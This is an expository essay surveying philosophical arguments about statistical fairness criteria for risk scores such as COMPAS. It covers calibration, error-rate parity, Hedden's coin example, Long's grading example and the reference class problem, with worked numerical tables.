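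In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) argues more cautiously that predictive parity and calibration concern what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how we treat people. She considers error rates more relevant to treatment and recommends comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. In ProPublica's counts, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so COMPAS erred mainly towards detention for Black defendants and towards release for white defendants.

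Equal ratios are a weaker requirement than equalized odds. Error rates of 10% and 20% in one group and 20% and 40% in another give the same ratio, although members of the second group are twice as likely to suffer either kind of error. Hellman sees unequal ratios as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the algorithm adds to an earlier injustice, but does not think they are unfair in themselves.

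Her main remedy is better prediction, if necessary by letting the algorithm use race to decide which other features to consider. Housing instability, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants. An algorithm that knows each defendant's race could then consider it only for white defendants. She argues that American constitutional law restricts this less than many developers assume.

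### Coins in two rooms

The best-known argument against the criteria is in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, by the philosopher Brian Hedden. He describes a prediction procedure that seems perfectly fair and checks which criteria it violates. If a fair procedure can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness. His procedure works as follows:

1. Everyone receives a coin at random. The coins are biased to different degrees, and each has a label with its true chance of landing heads.
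2. Everyone goes to room A or room B, also at random.
3. An algorithm reads each person's label and uses the number as their score. It predicts heads if the score is above 0.5 and tails if it is below.
4. Everyone tosses their coin once. To keep the numbers simple, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 coins labelled 0.75, of which 9 land heads | 10 coins labelled 0.6, of which 6 land heads |
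| Predicted tails | 8 coins labelled 0.125, of which 1 lands heads | 10 coins labelled 0.4, of which 4 land heads |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant information and predicts as well as anyone could, yet both kinds of mistake are more common in room B. Of the eleven criteria Hedden checks, the algorithm satisfies only calibration within groups. The ten it violates include equal error rates, predictive parity, demographic parity and the equal ratios that Hellman recommends. The cause is infra-marginality, since the coins in room B are all close to the threshold of 0.5. The impossibility theorems don't explain the violations, because the base rates are equal.

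Loi and Heitz (2022) point out in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that this does not contradict Hellman, because she never treats equal error rates as necessary for fairness. Hedden himself accepts that violating one of the ten criteria may be some evidence of unfairness.

The rooms are also very unusual groups. If we assigned these 40 people to two rooms of 20 at random, this exact division would come up about once in 138 billion attempts. If the rooms were large, random assignment would make the two mixtures of coins almost identical, so a large and lasting gap between real groups must have causes that the example leaves out. The example still refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, because one counterexample is enough. But it is little help in judging whether a particular gap between racial groups reflects unfairness.

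### Filbert's complaint

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, considers what someone in the group with the higher FPR could complain about, rather than looking for a fair procedure. A lecturer grades papers from two sections of 30 students each. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the lecturer gives are correct.

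| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers given a B | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, papers that deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| All papers that deserved an A | 20 | 10 |
| FPR (counting a B as positive) | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote a paper that deserved an A but received a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert can object to the mistake but not to being in Section 2. The lecturer would have graded his paper the same way in either section, so he has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1. Long argues that if a gap in error rates gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, it gives nobody a complaint about the procedure's fairness, and so cannot by itself make the procedure unfair.

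A variation of the example supports this. Suppose the lecturer had graded Section 1 more harshly and given 12 Bs, of which only 9 were correct. The FPR in Section 1 would be 15%, still far below the 40% in Section 2, but Filbert would now have reason to be glad he was in Section 2.

The lecturer's As are less reliable in Section 2, where only 6 of the 10 papers given an A deserve it, compared with 18 of 20 in Section 1. The grades are not calibrated within sections, although Long intends them to be. Correcting this flaw widens the gap between the FPRs. If each section has 90 papers, with the same proportions deserving each grade as before, and in both sections 80% of the papers given a B and 20% of those given an A deserve a B, the FPRs are 7% and 47%. Filbert still has no reason to prefer Section 1.

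Long also argues that equalizing the FPR can lead to absurd policies. The lecturer would have to grade Section 2 more leniently or Section 1 more harshly. If a city used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, it would have to set a higher score threshold for Black defendants than for white ones to equalize the FPRs. Equalizing the TPRs would have the same effect, because the TPR is also higher for Black defendants.

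Long thinks the criterion seems attractive because it would be right if we knew everyone's outcome in advance. Suppose 150 people are short enough for a caving trip, 50 of them men and 100 of them women, but there are only 120 places. A fair organiser would draw lots, giving everyone the same 20% chance of missing out (his figure of 25% is a slip). A court cannot do this for harmless defendants, because it does not know who they are. It can only decide how much risk justifies detention and apply that standard to the evidence.

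Like Corbett-Davies and colleagues, Long would allow a higher threshold for Black defendants if detention did more damage to them and their communities. He adds that the damage may grow as more harmless people from one neighbourhood are jailed. Because this harm would be the reason for the higher threshold, the court would need to estimate it. Matching the false positive rates would give the right threshold only by coincidence.

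### Why race is different from a room

Moving Filbert to another section would not change his paper, but a Black defendant who had been born white might have grown up in a different neighbourhood, had less contact with the police and received a lower score. He may therefore have a good reason to wish he belonged to the other group, which makes Long's first premise doubtful for race. But this reason comes from the influence of race on his record and would remain even if the two FPRs were equal, so it does not show that the gap between them measures the wrong done to him.

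In *People are not coins* (2022), Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues criticize Hedden's example for another reason. We can measure a coin's bias by tossing it many times, so its label describes the coin itself. A court cannot release the same defendant many times to see what he does, so it has to predict his behaviour from that of people who resemble him. Some philosophers think this conflicts with his right to be treated as an individual.

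Viganò and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that could set a driver's premium using either a model trained only on that driver's own record or one trained on data from many drivers of similar age and sex. With the second model, a careful driver may pay more because people like her drive badly. Viganò and colleagues accept that the benefits can justify this, but suggest that the benefits may be enough only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, which equalized odds might achieve.

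This reply leaves open whether fairness requires equalized odds, but gives little reason to believe that it does. Hedden extends his argument to any calibrated algorithm that predicts human behaviour, such as reoffending, which would include algorithms that learn from other people's data. If we randomly assign the people such an algorithm scores to two rooms, its error rates may differ between the rooms, but it does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room. It is also unclear how equal error rates would help someone who objects to being judged by other people's behaviour. The insurer still judges the careful driver by how other people drive, even if it overcharges careful drivers in another group just as often.

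A more serious difference between people and coins is that unjust treatment may have produced the base rates. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the score overstates their risk of committing crimes. Long agrees that courts should correct this, but he regards it as miscalibration with respect to the outcome that matters. If injustice has instead raised the actual rate of offending, for example by keeping people out of work, an accurate score can still lead a court to detain people for a risk that injustice created. Detaining them adds a second harm to the first, which Hellman calls compounding.

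Equalized odds only partly solves that problem. A useful classifier that satisfies it still gives positive predictions to a larger share of the group with the higher base rate. If past injustice raised that group's rate of reoffending, the group still bears the consequences. Someone who thinks such base rates should not count has more reason to demand demographic parity than equalized odds, or to look for a remedy outside the classifier.

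Hedden often prefers the second option. He compares it to what a city could do if it wanted to charge drivers for entering the centre at rush hour but worried about the effect on the poor. It could keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes. For risk scores, he mentions reparations, criminal justice reform and different thresholds for different groups. Different thresholds can also equalize error rates, so Hedden and a defender of the criteria could support the same policy while disagreeing about whether it corrects unfairness in the algorithm or in society.

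### Gaps that disappear when people join

An FPR gap can close because low-risk people join a group, as when the police arrest more harmless people and the court releases them. Similarly, suppose 30 more students join Section 2 in Long's original example, and all of them deserve and receive an A. Section 2's FPR falls from 4 in 10 to 4 in 40, the same as in Section 1, but Filbert's grade is still a B.

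An FPR gap cannot, by itself, measure a wrong that a classifier does to a particular person. If the gap had measured a wrong that the lecturer did to Filbert, the arrival of the new students would have put it right without any change in how he was treated, which is hard to believe.

A defender could answer that the gap concerns people's prospects. Before any grading, a student who knows only that she is in Section 2 and deserves an A does have a worse chance of getting one than her counterpart in Section 1, and the new students do change the average chance. But these prospects depend on who counts as a member of the group. For bail, the group could be every defendant or every resident, and the defender needs a moral reason to choose one. One possible reason is that the complaint is about policing and detention together, in which case residents are the right population and additional arrests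 should not count as an improvement.

The same test is also a problem for predictive parity and calibration. When group B gained more people with positive outcomes, its PPV rose, although the classifier treated the original members as before. A defender of these criteria can say that the newcomers changed how strongly a positive prediction indicates a positive outcome, and therefore what a judge should believe about the original members. This is convincing only if the newcomers are the right people to compare the original members with.

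### What a calibrated score means

Choosing the right people for such a comparison is an old problem in probability theory, called the reference class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the probability assigned to a person may depend on which group is used. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) argues that this undermines the most common defence of calibration, that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for people in different groups.

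In her example, an algorithm gives a score of 8, meant to indicate an 80% risk, to the same number of people in each of eight groups. The table shows how many people in each group turn out to have the predicted outcome.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, because 80% of both Black and white people with an 8 have the outcome. It is also calibrated by age, and by race and age combined. But it is not calibrated by sex, because 92.5% of men and 67.5% of women with an 8 have the outcome. Emily is white, 20 years old and female. Her risk is 80% if we go by her race or age, 67.5% if we go by her sex, and 70% if we use all three. Knowing that the score is calibrated by race does not help a judge choose which figure to use for Emily. Hu adds that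 a judge who already knew the right group for each person could look up the risk directly and would not need the reassurance of calibration.

COMPAS has a similar pattern, since its scores are roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. No imperfect score can be calibrated in every group, because we can always form a group from the people it got wrong. But a developer can calibrate a score within many overlapping groups at once, a technique called multicalibration. Roth and Tolbert argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem when an algorithm makes many predictions, though they cannot settle a single person's probability. This helps a court that wants fewer mistakes overall, but it doesn't answer Hu's objection about what one person's score means.

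Error rates can also be equal across races and across sexes but unequal across combinations of the two. Suppose the TPR is 90% for Black women and white men but 50% for Black men and white women, and all four groups have the same number of positives. The TPR is then 70% for each race and each sex, so the classifier satisfies equal opportunity by race and by sex. Stewart (2022) shows in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* that both calibration and equalized odds can fail for combinations of groups in this way. He also proves that removing a bias for one way of dividing people can make it impossible to remove it for another.

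The philosopher Benjamin Eva would first decide which groups matter, given their social and political history, and require fairness only between those. Hu objects that this may not comfort the individuals concerned. A score that is unfair to old drivers with good credit does not help them by being too generous to old drivers with bad credit.

### Calibration without fairness

Calibrated scores can also discriminate. A bank that scores people only by ZIP code, as in redlining, can refuse nearly all Black applicants even if its scores are calibrated. Stewart points out that scores are also calibrated if everyone gets their group's base rate. With the base rates in ProPublica's data, every Black defendant would get a score of 51% and every white defendant 39%. A court that detained everyone scoring above 45% would detain all the Black defendants and none of the white ones. A harmless Black defendant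 would surely have a complaint, even though the scores are calibrated within groups.

Calibration sometimes requires using group membership. Hedden imagines coins without labels, where all we know is that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. Scores are then calibrated only if they depend on the room. If fairness also requires an algorithm to ignore people's groups, the two requirements conflict, and Hedden says he would be inclined to give up the requirement to ignore groups.

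Long accepts that calibration is not enough for fairness, because a calibrated score can be needlessly inaccurate and a court can choose a bad threshold. But he thinks fairness requires calibration when mistakes are equally harmful for everyone. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for Black defendants. A judge who doesn't know this and detains everyone with an 8 is in effect applying a lower risk threshold to Black defendants. This is a good answer to Hellman's claim that calibration concerns only belief, because a false belief about the score leads to unequal treatment. But it applies only if the judge takes the scores at face value, since a judge who knows about the miscalibration can correct for it.

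Others deny that calibration is always required. Loi and Heitz equate unfairness with a form of discrimination that makes people worse off because they belong to a socially salient group. In their example of a recommendation system, miscalibrated scores discriminate in this way, so fairness requires calibration there. In their other example, a decision-maker uses miscalibrated scores but neither group is worse off, because the error rates are equal. Lippert-Rasmussen observes in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that we do not usually consider a hiring process biased just because it is not calibrated, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

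Some philosophers have looked for a weaker condition that keeps what is attractive about calibration and is compatible with equalized odds. Eva's proposal, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that this is still too strong. If positives have the average score x in both groups and negatives have the average score y, the groups' averages differ by

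(p_A − p_B) × (x − y)

When the base rates differ, this equals p_A − p_B only if x − y = 1, which means perfect prediction. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) show in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* that an imperfect score can satisfy both equalized odds and a condition they call Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies. This compatibility does not settle whether fairness requires Spanning.

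### Definition, constraint or prompt for investigation

People disagree partly because they use the criteria for different purposes. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* sorts these uses by the assumptions behind them. An auditor who calls a tool unfair because its error rates differ, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, assumes that equal error rates are necessary for fairness. A developer who trains a model to have equal error rates and then calls it fair assumes that they are sufficient, and someone who defines fairness as equal error rates assumes that they are both necessary and sufficient.

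Many computer scientists call the criteria definitions of fairness, which is the hardest use of them to defend. The coin example is a strong argument that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness, and the example with a TPR of 70% for each race and each sex shows that they are not sufficient. Loi and his co-authors can still hold that unequal prospects are unfair, but only by arguing that a person's actual behaviour, rather than the evidence about it, justifies the decision. They would then have to explain what is unfair in the coin example.

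Hardt and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues use the criteria as constraints when they adjust or train a classifier. Fleisher thinks this use presupposes that satisfying a criterion makes the classifier fair, but a constraint can be useful without guaranteeing fairness. A speed limit is useful even though some fast drivers are safe and some slow ones are dangerous. A regulator could likewise limit error-rate gaps, because outsiders can check them and large gaps often go together with real harm. The regulator would have to show that the limit does more good than harm in each case, including to the people who lose loans or go to jail because of it. Viganò and colleagues also think that equalized odds may be a moral constraint on predictions about people, though they do not claim to have proved it.

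The criteria have the widest support as a prompt for investigation. Fleisher argues that a violation is only potential evidence of unfairness, and that its weight depends on the task and on what people already know about it. Hellman holds a similar view. Hedden and Long accept that a gap in error rates can be a reason to look more closely, and Hardt and colleagues recommend doing so when their own criteria are violated.

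How strongly a gap in error rates suggests that a tool is unfair depends on how often fair tools produce such a gap, which varies with the dataset. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all risk tools are unfair, and 95% of the unfair ones have a large gap. If the groups' base rates differ so much that 80% of fair tools also have a large gap, finding one raises the probability that a tool is unfair only from 50% to 54%. If the groups have similar risk distributions and only 10% of fair tools have a large gap, the probability rises to 90%.

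Some researchers think all three uses focus on the wrong thing. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best unclearly related to what happens to people, so we have to study the algorithm in the organisation that uses it. The economist Maximilian Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they treat any departure from maximum profit as bias. He would measure how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. For a bail score, that would mean finding out how the court's use of it affected defendants and their communities, which no table of predictions and outcomes contains.
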